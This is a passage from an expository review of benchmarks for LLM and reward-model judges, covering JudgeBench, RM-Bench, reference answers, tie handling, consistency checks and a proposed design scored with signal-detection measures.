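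A judge can therefore score low on JudgeBench because it does not know enough mathematics, or because it knows enough but fails to follow the argument in the answer. The benchmark tests both understanding an answer and determining whether it is true. Giving the judge the correct answer would largely separate the two.

The choice of model that writes the answers matters as well. For comparison, Tan and colleagues made 270 pairs from attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

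| Judge | Pairs by GPT-4o | Pairs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more accurate than GPT-4o at judging GPT-4o's answers, but less accurate at judging Claude's. This follows from how the pairs were selected, because every pair contains a mistake that the answering model made and might make again when it judges. A judge's rank can depend on which model's mistakes it has to find. GPT-4o also did slightly worse on Claude's pairs than on its own, so Claude's pairs were probably harder in general.

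### RM-Bench: every answer in three styles

A judge benchmark can also systematically vary how the right and wrong answers are presented. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) does this for reward models. Its introductory example is about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in which a cat is both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct answer is that it illustrates quantum superposition. A wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", and another wrong answer adds a remark about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics. A reward model scored these three answers 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66. The error barely changed the score, and the longest answer scored highest.

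The benchmark covers four areas, and its wrong answers were produced in different ways. For general questions, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and then, under a prompt meant to override its usual behaviour, a version with factual errors. People checked both. For mathematics and code, GPT-4o made several attempts, and known results and software tests were used to find a right one and a wrong one. For safety, the right response is to refuse a dangerous request, or to answer one that only sounds dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The harmful answers came from a Llama model without safety training, so the two answers in those pairs come from different sources.

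Each answer exists in a concise version, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with markdown. GPT-4o made the plain version by removing the formatting from the markdown one, and the concise version by summarising the plain one. Combining three versions of the right answer with three of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per question:

| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed, with markdown |
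|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Right answer detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Right answer detailed, with markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

Easy accuracy is the average over the three comparisons in which the right answer has the more elaborate style. Hard accuracy is the average over the three in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. These are conflict pairs, because a preference for detail and formatting favors the wrong answer. Normal accuracy is the average over the three in which both answers have the same style.

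The table below compares three imaginary judges with four of the nearly 40 reward models that Liu and colleagues tested:

| Judge | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges only content, without errors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always prefers the more elaborate style | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Always prefers the plainer style | 0% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
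| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

Skywork's model had the highest average. When the styles matched, it chose the right answer about three quarters of the time, so it had some ability to judge content. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, its accuracy fell by 28 points to slightly below chance. The difference between these two accuracies shows how often style outweighed content that the model could otherwise judge correctly.

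The last two models have almost the same average, but BTRM is biased towards elaborate answers and SOLAR towards plain ones. On a benchmark made up only of hard comparisons, SOLAR would score 69.4% and BTRM 34.5%, although BTRM is slightly better when the styles match. LLMBar's adversarial set can't show this, because it has no matching pairs in which the right answer is the more polished one. In RM-Bench, a judge biased against elaborate answers gains on the hard comparisons and loses on the easy ones.

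The overall average depends a lot on the safety questions. Skywork's model scored 95.7% on those, 69.5% on general questions, 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code. Leaving out safety would lower its average from 70.1% to 61.5%. Telling a refusal from bomb-making instructions is much easier than finding a faulty line in a program, and whether to answer a borderline request is partly a question of policy. On the hard comparisons in mathematics and code, the model scored only 28.4% and 30.7%.

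A separate correctness score does little to solve the problem if the model can't detect errors. Nemotron-340B-Reward scores correctness and verbosity separately, but Liu and colleagues found that its correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong answers only on safety. In mathematics and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

Presentation still gives some clues to the right answer in RM-Bench. For general questions, wrong answers are about 16% longer than right ones in both detailed styles (406 tokens against 351 in plain text, and 489 against 423 with markdown). A judge that prefers shorter answers would therefore score slightly higher even on comparisons that count as equal in style. In mathematics and code, the lengths are almost the same. The concise versions may also lose content, since a summary of a proof can leave out steps that a reader needs. This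 gives a judge a reason to prefer the full version, but not a sufficient one if the full version is wrong.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's score on the benchmark predicts the performance of a chatbot trained with that model. Reward models with better scores tended to produce chatbots that did better on mathematics, code and safety tests. The correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench, an older benchmark for reward models. Neither correlation was statistically significant (p = 0.07 and p = 0.51), and the study used only four pairs of reward model and chatbot. The researchers also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code. They did this because answers to coding questions usually look alike, but choosing the measure by subject makes a high correlation easier to find.

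### How judges from 2026 do on these benchmarks

Most of the judges above date from 2023 and 2024. The 21 judges in *JudgeProfile* are more recent, and they also assessed pairs from JudgeBench and RM-Bench. Kimi-K3 did best on JudgeBench, choosing the right answer in 144 of 154 pairs (93.5%). Even Qwen3.5-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 81.2%.

These scores aren't directly comparable with o3-mini's 80.9%, because *JudgeProfile* showed each pair in only one order, where guessing gives 50%. The study also used a different set of 617 pairs, which suggests that it combined the 350 by GPT-4o with most or all of the 270 by Claude. But if Kimi-K3 were equally accurate in the other order, it would judge at least 87% of pairs correctly in both orders, even if it got entirely different pairs wrong each time. Together with the 95.6% that Norman and colleagues found for Claude Opus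 4.6, this shows that the better judges can now recognise correct answers to most of the questions that were too hard for GPT-4o.

Progress has been uneven across models and tasks. Llama-4-Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, scored 66.9% on the same JudgeBench pairs. The judges also did much worse on IF-RewardBench, a 2026 benchmark that, like LLMBar, tests whether they can tell if answers follow instructions. Kimi-K3 scored 73.8% on it, and the 21 judges averaged 54.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Verdicts that the software couldn't read counted as errors, so some scores may be too low. Even so, a judge that can tell which solution to a competition problem is right may still miss that an answer ignored part of a request.

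*JudgeProfile* used only one of RM-Bench's nine comparisons, the concise right answer against the detailed wrong answer with markdown, in which style favours the wrong answer most strongly. Kimi-K3 scored 83.6% on these pairs, and Mistral-Small-24B, the judge that gave its largest positive weight to formatting, scored 29.7%. Kimi-K3 might have made some of its errors even if both answers had the same style, but the study has no such pairs to compare.

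### When style gives away the label

The study's experiment with new weights for the judges' existing attribute comparisons shows how much the choice of pairs can affect a score. These are some of the results, before and after the change of weights:

| Judge | JudgeBench | RM-Bench pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.5% → 80.5% | 83.6% → 99.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 88.3% → 77.3% | 81.5% → 99.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.4% → 66.9% | 62.6% → 95.5% |
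| Mistral-Small-24B | 61.7% → 63.6% | 29.7% → 94.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 60.4% → 75.3% | 67.8% → 95.8% |
| Average of 21 judges | 73.2% → 70.9% | 65.1% → 94.4% |

Kimi-K3 could reach its near-perfect result on RM-Bench without learning to find the errors, since only the way its existing comparisons were combined had changed. In these pairs, the right answer is always the concise one. The longer answer is right in only 3.8% of them, so always choosing the shorter answer would score about 96%, well above the accuracy of Kimi-K3's own verdicts. Some of the 87 attributes, such as verbosity, detail and formatting, describe this difference, and the fitting procedure could use them to predict the label almost perfectly. Mistral-Small-24B's rise from 29.7% to 94.1% probably has the same explanation. The model could already tell which answer was more formatted and only needed to count that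 against the answer instead of in its favour.

*JudgeProfile* itself attributes the gain to this choice of pairs. The full RM-Bench grid has less of this problem, because the rule "choose the shorter answer" would get nearly all the hard comparisons right, get nearly all the easy ones wrong and score around 50% on the rest. Style reveals the label only if someone fits or trains a judge on the hard comparisons alone.

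On JudgeBench, the same procedure made Kimi-K3 wrong on 20 of the 144 pairs it had previously got right. The paper does not explain why, but there are plausible reasons. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so changing the weights on style would probably help little. That leaves attributes such as final-answer correctness, but a comparison on an attribute counted only if the judge gave the same verdict in both orders, which was unusually rare on JudgeBench. When two judges chose different winners, both had a usable comparison on only 9% of attributes, the lowest share in any of the 17 datasets. If Kimi-K3 had no consistent verdict on correctness for a pair, the fitted model had to rely on the other available attributes, such as clarity or depth. The fitted model also had only 463 training pairs from which to estimate 87 weights.

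Some weak judges improved on JudgeBench, most of all DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, which rose from 50.6% to 66.9%. Its overall verdicts were no better than guessing, and making many separate comparisons may have averaged out some of its errors. Kimi-K3 probably solves most of the problems when it gives an overall verdict, so for a judge like this, a fixed sum of attributes is a poor substitute for working out the answer.

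## What a benchmark of semantic content judgement would need to measure

JudgeBench tests reading and knowledge together. Because every pair in LLMBar, JudgeBench and RM-Bench has a better answer, none of them shows whether a judge invents a preference when two answers are equally good. A benchmark that isolates content judgement would need to fix both problems. Researchers have already built and tested most of the parts of such a benchmark.

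### Giving the judge the correct answer

In 2024, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues tested how well judges do when they receive the correct answer along with the response. Their paper, *Judging the Judges*, has the same title as Soumik's. Nine models answered 400 questions from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with short reference answers. Eleven language models and two simple rules then marked each answer as correct or incorrect. One rule accepted an answer if it exactly matched a reference answer, and the other accepted it if it contained one.

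People found the task easy. Three annotators marked 1,200 answers, and on average each matched the majority 98.5% of the time. This implies that any two of them agreed on about 97% of answers, compared with 81% of pairs on MT-Bench, even with ties left out. The LLM judges were less reliable. Scott's π, a chance-corrected measure similar to Cohen's kappa, was 0.96 for people, 0.88 for the best judge, Llama-3-70B, and 0.87 for GPT-4 Turbo.

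The two judges handled most errors well but usually accepted under-specified answers. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of under-specified ones. For Llama-3-70B, the figures were 96.6% and 23.3%. In the paper's example, the question asks for the five Tudor monarchs, and "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" counts as wrong because three of the names lack a numeral. Many teachers would accept that answer, so some of these failures may come from disagreement about how strict to be rather than from misreading.

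Some weaker judges accepted "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to a quiz question, or rejected an answer copied word for word from the references. Llama-2-70B accepted many dummy answers like "Yes" and "Sure" even though it agreed fairly well with people on real answers. Dummy answers are easy to add to a benchmark.

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) used longer responses to questions about documents such as encyclopedia passages and company reports. Three expert annotators scored each of 1,994 responses 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a correct answer. The average kappa between two annotators was 0.80. Of the 54 models tested as judges, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 27 of those also agreed with individual annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

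The second requirement is needed because a judge can be consistently too harsh and still correlate strongly with human scores. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that scores responses about 0.3 points too low. Its correlation with human scores could be 0.95 while its kappa is only 0.45.

Llama-3-70B, a model from 2024, had the highest correlation in the study (0.88), and GPT-5-chat came 33rd (0.81). If the test depended mainly on knowledge, one would expect the newer model to do better. Perhaps most large models can do the comparison, and the remaining differences reflect how strictly they mark partial answers. The study also labels four models "super-consistent" because they agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. But a judge can do that just by siding with the majority, and the study judged "more" against the spread of only three human kappas.

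Later studies also report high agreement, although it varies by task. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge given the correct answer matched a human annotator on 98% to 100% of items, depending on the type of question. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents remember long tasks, agreement was 92.7%.

### When the reference is incomplete or the judge ignores it

Judges given a reference tend to reject too many answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) counted 66 wrongly rejected answers and only 5 wrongly accepted ones among 624, and found that most of the wrong rejections came from incomplete references. In 26 other cases, annotators accepted an answer that was incorrect according to the dataset's references. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges that saw retrieved facts gave them 0.65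 to 0.78. The lower scores don't necessarily mean that the judges misread anything, because the references were missing correct answers.

A benchmark has to state how complete an answer must be, and give people and judges the same rule, because judges can be too lenient or too strict about vague answers. On TriviaQA, GPT-4 Turbo was too lenient about under-specified answers by the rules of one study. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which used legal questions, the judge was too strict by that study's standards. It agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. It rejected another 10.8% that people had accepted, for example because an answer was consistent with the official one but less specific, and accepted only 0.9% that people had rejected.

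A judge may also disregard the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones, so that a judge following the reference should accept a response that repeats the wrong answer. Many judges became much less reliable because they relied on what they already knew, and changing the prompt did not solve the problem. Supplying the answer therefore doesn't fully separate a judge's ability to read from its knowledge, although resisting a false reference may be good in ordinary use. Questions about invented facts, such as the opening hours of a fictional museum, would separate the two better because the judge would have no prior knowledge of the answer.

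The opposite set-up measures the influence of knowledge. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), judges first wrote their own answer and used it as the reference. They then judged better where that answer was right and worse where it was wrong. If a benchmark ran each item with and without a supplied reference, the difference between the two scores would give a rough estimate of how many errors come from missing knowledge.

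### Pairs with no difference in content

A camera sensor produces a small signal, called dark current, even in complete darkness. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to LLM judges. It tests three open models on pairs in which both answers are empty, blank or identical, and allows them to declare a tie. Any verdict that names a winner is therefore a false preference.

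Answers to each task were also written to contain between zero and five required elements. Each better answer kept all the elements of the one below it and added another, so it was clear which was better. Answers to the same task had similar lengths. Other pairs contained the same elements in different words. The judges saw every pair in both orders, so that a preference for an answer could be distinguished from a preference for a position.

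| Measure | What it counts | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark current | Verdicts naming a winner between empty, blank or identical answers | 66.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Raw false preference | Verdicts naming a winner when only the wording differs | 100% | 99.2% | 25.8% |
| Stable cross-sensitivity | Such pairs in which the same answer wins in both orders | 3.3% | 45.0% | 0% |
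| Positional false preference | Such pairs in which the same position wins in both orders | 96.7% | 53.3% | 8.3% |
| Target sensitivity | Verdicts choosing the answer with one extra element | 61% | at least 75% | 94% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B named a winner in almost every equal pair. Llama-3.1-8B nearly always chose by position, while Qwen2.5-14B often preferred the same wording even when the order changed. Those choices by Qwen2.5-14B were responses to presentation, and a readable layout or clearer phrasing might justify them if the test were partly meant to measure style.

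A judge can also name a winner in one order and declare a tie in the other. The measures then add up as follows:

raw false preference = stable cross-sensitivity + positional false preference + (one-sided verdicts) / 2

The last term is halved because the judge picks a winner in only one of the two verdicts. For Qwen2.5-32B, 35% of pairs were one-sided, which gives 0% + 8.3% + 17.5% = 25.8%.

Usami and colleagues then told Qwen2.5-32B more firmly to declare a tie if the answers differed only in wording, style, fluency or length. Its false preferences fell from 25.8% to zero. But when one answer had one extra element, the model now chose it only 50% of the time, down from 94%, and otherwise declared a tie. It never chose the worse answer under either prompt, and it still detected every difference of five elements. If the benchmark had left out pairs with small differences in content, the strict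 prompt would have looked like a pure improvement.

The form of the question affects ties as well. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers one at a time from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs were tied. On 3,662 tied pairs where the reference label favoured one answer, direct comparison produced a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. Equal scores therefore don't show that a judge considers the content equal. A benchmark should use direct comparison and allow "tie" as a verdict.

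### Consistency checks that need no labels

Labels are expensive, so it would help to find bad judges without them. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, look for verdicts that contradict each other. They had judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions, in all 15 pairings and both orders. One measure is the share of pairs in which the judge's preference between the two answers changes when their order is reversed. The other is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one of these verdicts has to change.

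The easy set has answers from six models of very different quality, and the hard set has six answers from one model. These are some of the results for the share of inconsistent pairs:

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The human figures aren't directly comparable with the model figures. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of a pair to different people so that nobody would remember an earlier verdict. Two people with different tastes would count as inconsistent even if each always gave the same verdict. For a model, the same measure shows how often one judge gives the same verdict in both orders.

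If there is a correct ranking, the correct verdicts are consistent with each other. A judge that contradicts itself must therefore have made at least as many mistakes as the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to remove the contradictions. On the hard set, that number averaged 4.1 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 30 verdicts per question, so at least about 14% of its verdicts were wrong. Where the best answer is a matter of taste, a contradiction still shows that the judge is unstable, but there may be no correct ranking.

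A consistency test can't set an upper limit on a judge's error rate. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would get a nearly perfect score without reading either answer, because its rankings are consistent and don't depend on the order of the answers. A judge that always prefers the worse answer would do equally well. However, Feng and colleagues found that inconsistency correlated at 0.80 with the error rates of thirteen models on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. Inconsistency is a useful warning sign among ordinary models, since the better ones tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, but the correlation might disappear among judges trained to be consistent.

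*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) gives an example of consistent judges that disagree with people. Two small models scored 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers.

| Judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with people | Average excess over human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 23.0 points |
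| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 9.5 points |

Llama-3-8B repeated its own judgements more reliably than the other model, but its scores were further from the human scores. On mathematics, the correlation between the two was 0.03. The human scores were overall ratings, but the average correlation between two annotators was 0.97, so differences in taste between them can't explain the gap. The experiment is weak evidence about current judges, because both models are small and the answers came from a tiny version of GPT-2, a model first released in 2019. It does show that a judge's consistency is a poor test of whether its judgements are right.

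Agreement between different judges has the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) identifies 51 items on which all nine judges in a panel were wrong.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that reliability statistics from educational testing can be even more misleading. One common statistic, KR-20, measures how consistently the items of a test rank the people who take it. When applied to an LLM judge, it reflects the set of answers at least as much as the judge. Zhu wrote 210 short science answers, each with a checklist of ten claims it might contain. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked them, and 180 of its replies were usable. KR-20 was 0.522 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.7%, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

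Correct labels allowed Zhu to measure the two kinds of error separately. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, so nearly all of its errors were lenient.

### What a score is worth without any judgement

A benchmark also needs a floor, meaning the score one can reach without judging anything. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) compared prompted judges with perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log probability that the model assigns to each successive token, so calculating it doesn't involve asking the model to judge the text. Predictable text has low perplexity and therefore scores well.

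The study used eight datasets with human ratings. These are correlations with those ratings, averaged over several models:

| What people rated | Perplexity | Judge prompted with a full rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Completeness | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, several criteria | 0.16 | 0.39 |

Perplexity did best in a group of criteria that the paper calls "content-based", with a correlation of 0.51, against 0.44 for prompting. That name is misleading, because these criteria mostly concern how well the text presents its content, such as whether it is fluent. Perplexity was nearly useless for judging groundedness, which is whether a conversational reply draws on the facts supplied. For Llama-3-70B, its correlation was 0.08, against 0.30 for prompting.

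A correlation of 0.4 with human ratings of fluency is therefore not evidence that a judge understood the text. Prompted judges did add something on reasoning tasks, but even there most of the models rarely gave low scores, and only GPT-4 marked logically incorrect answers as bad with any regularity. GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.68 with human ratings of logical correctness, compared with 0.34 for Llama-3-70B.

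But perplexity partly depends on content. Murugadoss and colleagues measured it with the task description in the context, and after a question about the capital of France, a model gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Lyon". Designers should also test rules that ignore correctness, such as choosing the longer answer, the one with more formatting or the one in first position. The surface predictor that matched 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes is one such baseline.

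Simple rules can also do well if the benchmark only compares rankings. On TriviaQA, the rule that looked for a reference inside each answer had a Scott's π of only 0.64, but its ranking of the nine models correlated at 0.99 with the human ranking. The rule marked individual answers unreliably, but its errors affected the models in similar ways. A benchmark of content judgement therefore has to score individual verdicts.

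### A two-by-two design

These requirements fit into a design that changes content and presentation separately. The three answers about the shortest day in the solar system, together with a plain wrong one, are enough to fill it:

| | Presentation the same | Presentation changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Content the same** | Two copies of the polished answer. Correct verdict: tie | Plain / polished. Correct verdict: tie |
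| **Content changed** | Polished / polished but wrong. Correct verdict: the first | Plain / polished but wrong, and polished / plain but wrong. Correct verdict: the first |

The top row measures false preferences. If they occur mainly in the right-hand cell, the judge is responding to presentation. If they also occur between identical answers, its choices are random or depend on position. The bottom left cell tests whether the judge detects an error when presentation favours neither answer.

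The bottom right cell needs equal numbers of pairs where the response with better content is more polished and pairs where it is less polished. If the cell had only the second kind, the conflict pairs, a judge could pass by choosing the less polished response, as the reversed reward model nearly did on LLMBar. Comparing a judge's verdicts on the two kinds shows how often presentation changes its verdict about content.

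The benchmark should show the judge every pair of answers in both orders. The prompt should tell the judge to choose the answer with the better content and to declare a tie if the answers say the same thing. In at least one run, the prompt should also give the correct answer, so that the score depends as little as possible on what the judge knows.

### Scoring the design

Two rates summarise the results:

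hit rate = verdicts choosing the better content / all verdicts on pairs whose content differs

false preference rate = verdicts naming a winner / all verdicts on pairs with the same content

Neither is enough by itself. A judge that always declares a tie has no false preferences, and a judge can raise its hit rate by naming a winner whenever it has the slightest doubt. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the willingness to report a difference. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, applies it to models that distinguish true statements from false ones. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies it to models that refuse unsafe requests. For a judge, the discrimination index would be

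d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false preference rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A second number, the criterion, describes how cautious the judge is:

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false preference rate)] / 2

A low c means the judge readily names a winner. Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, researchers usually add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total.

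Take two imaginary judges, with equal numbers of verdicts in all four cells:

| Result | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Same content, same presentation: names a winner | 5% | 2% |
| Same content, changed presentation: names a winner | 75% | 8% |
| **False preference rate** | **40%** | **5%** |
| Changed content, same presentation: chooses the better content | 90% | 80% |
| Better content also more polished: chooses it | 98% | 82% |
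| Conflict pairs: chooses the better content | 82% | 78% |
| **Hit rate** | **90%** | **80%** |

The calculation is

A: d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.40) = 1.28 + 0.25 ≈ 1.53

B: d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.05) = 0.84 + 1.64 ≈ 2.49

Judge A finds more of the real differences, but Judge B better distinguishes them from differences in presentation. Their criteria are −0.51 and 0.40, so A names a winner much more readily.

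Calculated separately for each column, d′ is 2.93 for A and 2.90 for B when presentation stays the same, so they detect changes in content about equally well. The gap comes from the cases where presentation changes, in which d′ falls to 0.61 for A and 2.25 for B.

A preference benchmark could easily rank A and B the other way round. Suppose it has 100 pairs of answers whose presentation differs. In 50 of them the content differs too, and people choose the answer with better content. In the other 50 the content is the same, and people choose the more polished answer. If all the false preferences favour polish, A agrees with people on 45 of the first 50 pairs and 37.5 of the second 50, or about 83% overall. B agrees on 40 and 4, or 44%.

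The index d′ can also help assess the strict prompt that Usami and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B. They argue that the prompt made the judge more cautious without making it better at telling answers apart, but they did not calculate d′. With the usual correction, their figures for a difference of one element give a d′ of about 2.2 under the ordinary prompt and 2.6 under the strict one. The strict-prompt value is uncertain because it rests on zero false preferences in 120 verdicts. If the true rate were 3.1%, the upper end of the paper's margin of error, d′ would be about 1.9. The data are therefore compatible with no change in discrimination. The same can't be assumed for every setting, since Cacioli found that raising a model's temperature, which makes its output more random, changed both its caution and its ability to discriminate.

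The index has weaknesses. It comes from experiments with two possible responses, whereas a judge here has three. It also counts a wrong choice and an unnecessary tie as the same miss. A judge that guesses will score below zero. For example, if it picks a random winner in 40% of all pairs, its hit rate is 20% and its d′ is about −0.6. The result is also imprecise when errors are rare. If B gives five false preferences in 100 independent verdicts, the margin of error on that rate alone allows its d′ to be anywhere from about 2.1 to 2.9. To tell good judges apart, a benchmark would need several hundred pairs in which both responses have the same content.

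A low d′ also doesn't always mean that a judge fails to understand the content. A judge that never misses an error but uses presentation to break ties would name a winner in every pair whose presentation differs, whether or not the content differs. Its d′ on those pairs would be around zero, even though it would get all the conflict pairs right. It would have failed to follow the instruction to declare ties, but its understanding of the content may be perfect. Any report of the results should therefore include accuracy on conflict pairs alongside d′.

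### The costs of control

Controlled edits are artificial. Usami and colleagues used only ten tasks. A missing element on a checklist is also much easier to define than a misleading explanation, and real chatbots make errors that follow from a plausible misunderstanding and may affect several paragraphs. Zhu made the task somewhat more realistic by often replacing a missing claim with a sentence of similar length that said something else about the same topic. A benchmark would still need pairs of natural answers, like those in JudgeBench, to check whether success on edited answers carries over to natural ones.

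The labels can also be wrong even when an experimenter made the edit. In the study by Ji and colleagues, 7.5% of the presentation rewrites failed to preserve the substance. If a benchmark used these rewrites unchecked, a perfect judge could have a false preference rate of 7.5%. Annotators can remove the faulty pairs before testing. But if they also remove every pair on which they disagree, the benchmark will contain few of the hardest cases to judge, such as hedged claims and slightly incomplete answers.

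Checking specialist content requires people who understand it. *Judge's Verdict* required annotators to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot phase of 350 tasks before working on the real ones. Good references can reduce this burden. *Beyond Case Law* had two of its authors check the legal answers, and they reached a kappa of 0.88 because they had the official answers and the relevant documents in front of them. A specialist still has to write the references, but doesn't have to read every response.

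Open-ended tasks are harder to fit into the design. An evaluator can check whether a travel post about Hawaii describes real places and covers what the user asked for, but not whether its tone is correct. A benchmark that treated tone as a nuisance variable would leave out much of what makes the post good. Usami and colleagues make the same point about their own measures, which count a judge's sensitivity to style as a fault only because their checklist defines what the judge should look for.

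For such tasks, a benchmark could ask for separate verdicts on content and preference, and compare only the content verdict with objective labels. Mikhailov and colleagues already ask judges for a verdict of A, B or tie on each of five criteria, either all in one reply or in a separate call for each. The two-by-two pairs would show whether an attractive layout still affects the content verdict. That verdict should stay the same when only the layout changes, although the preference verdict may change.
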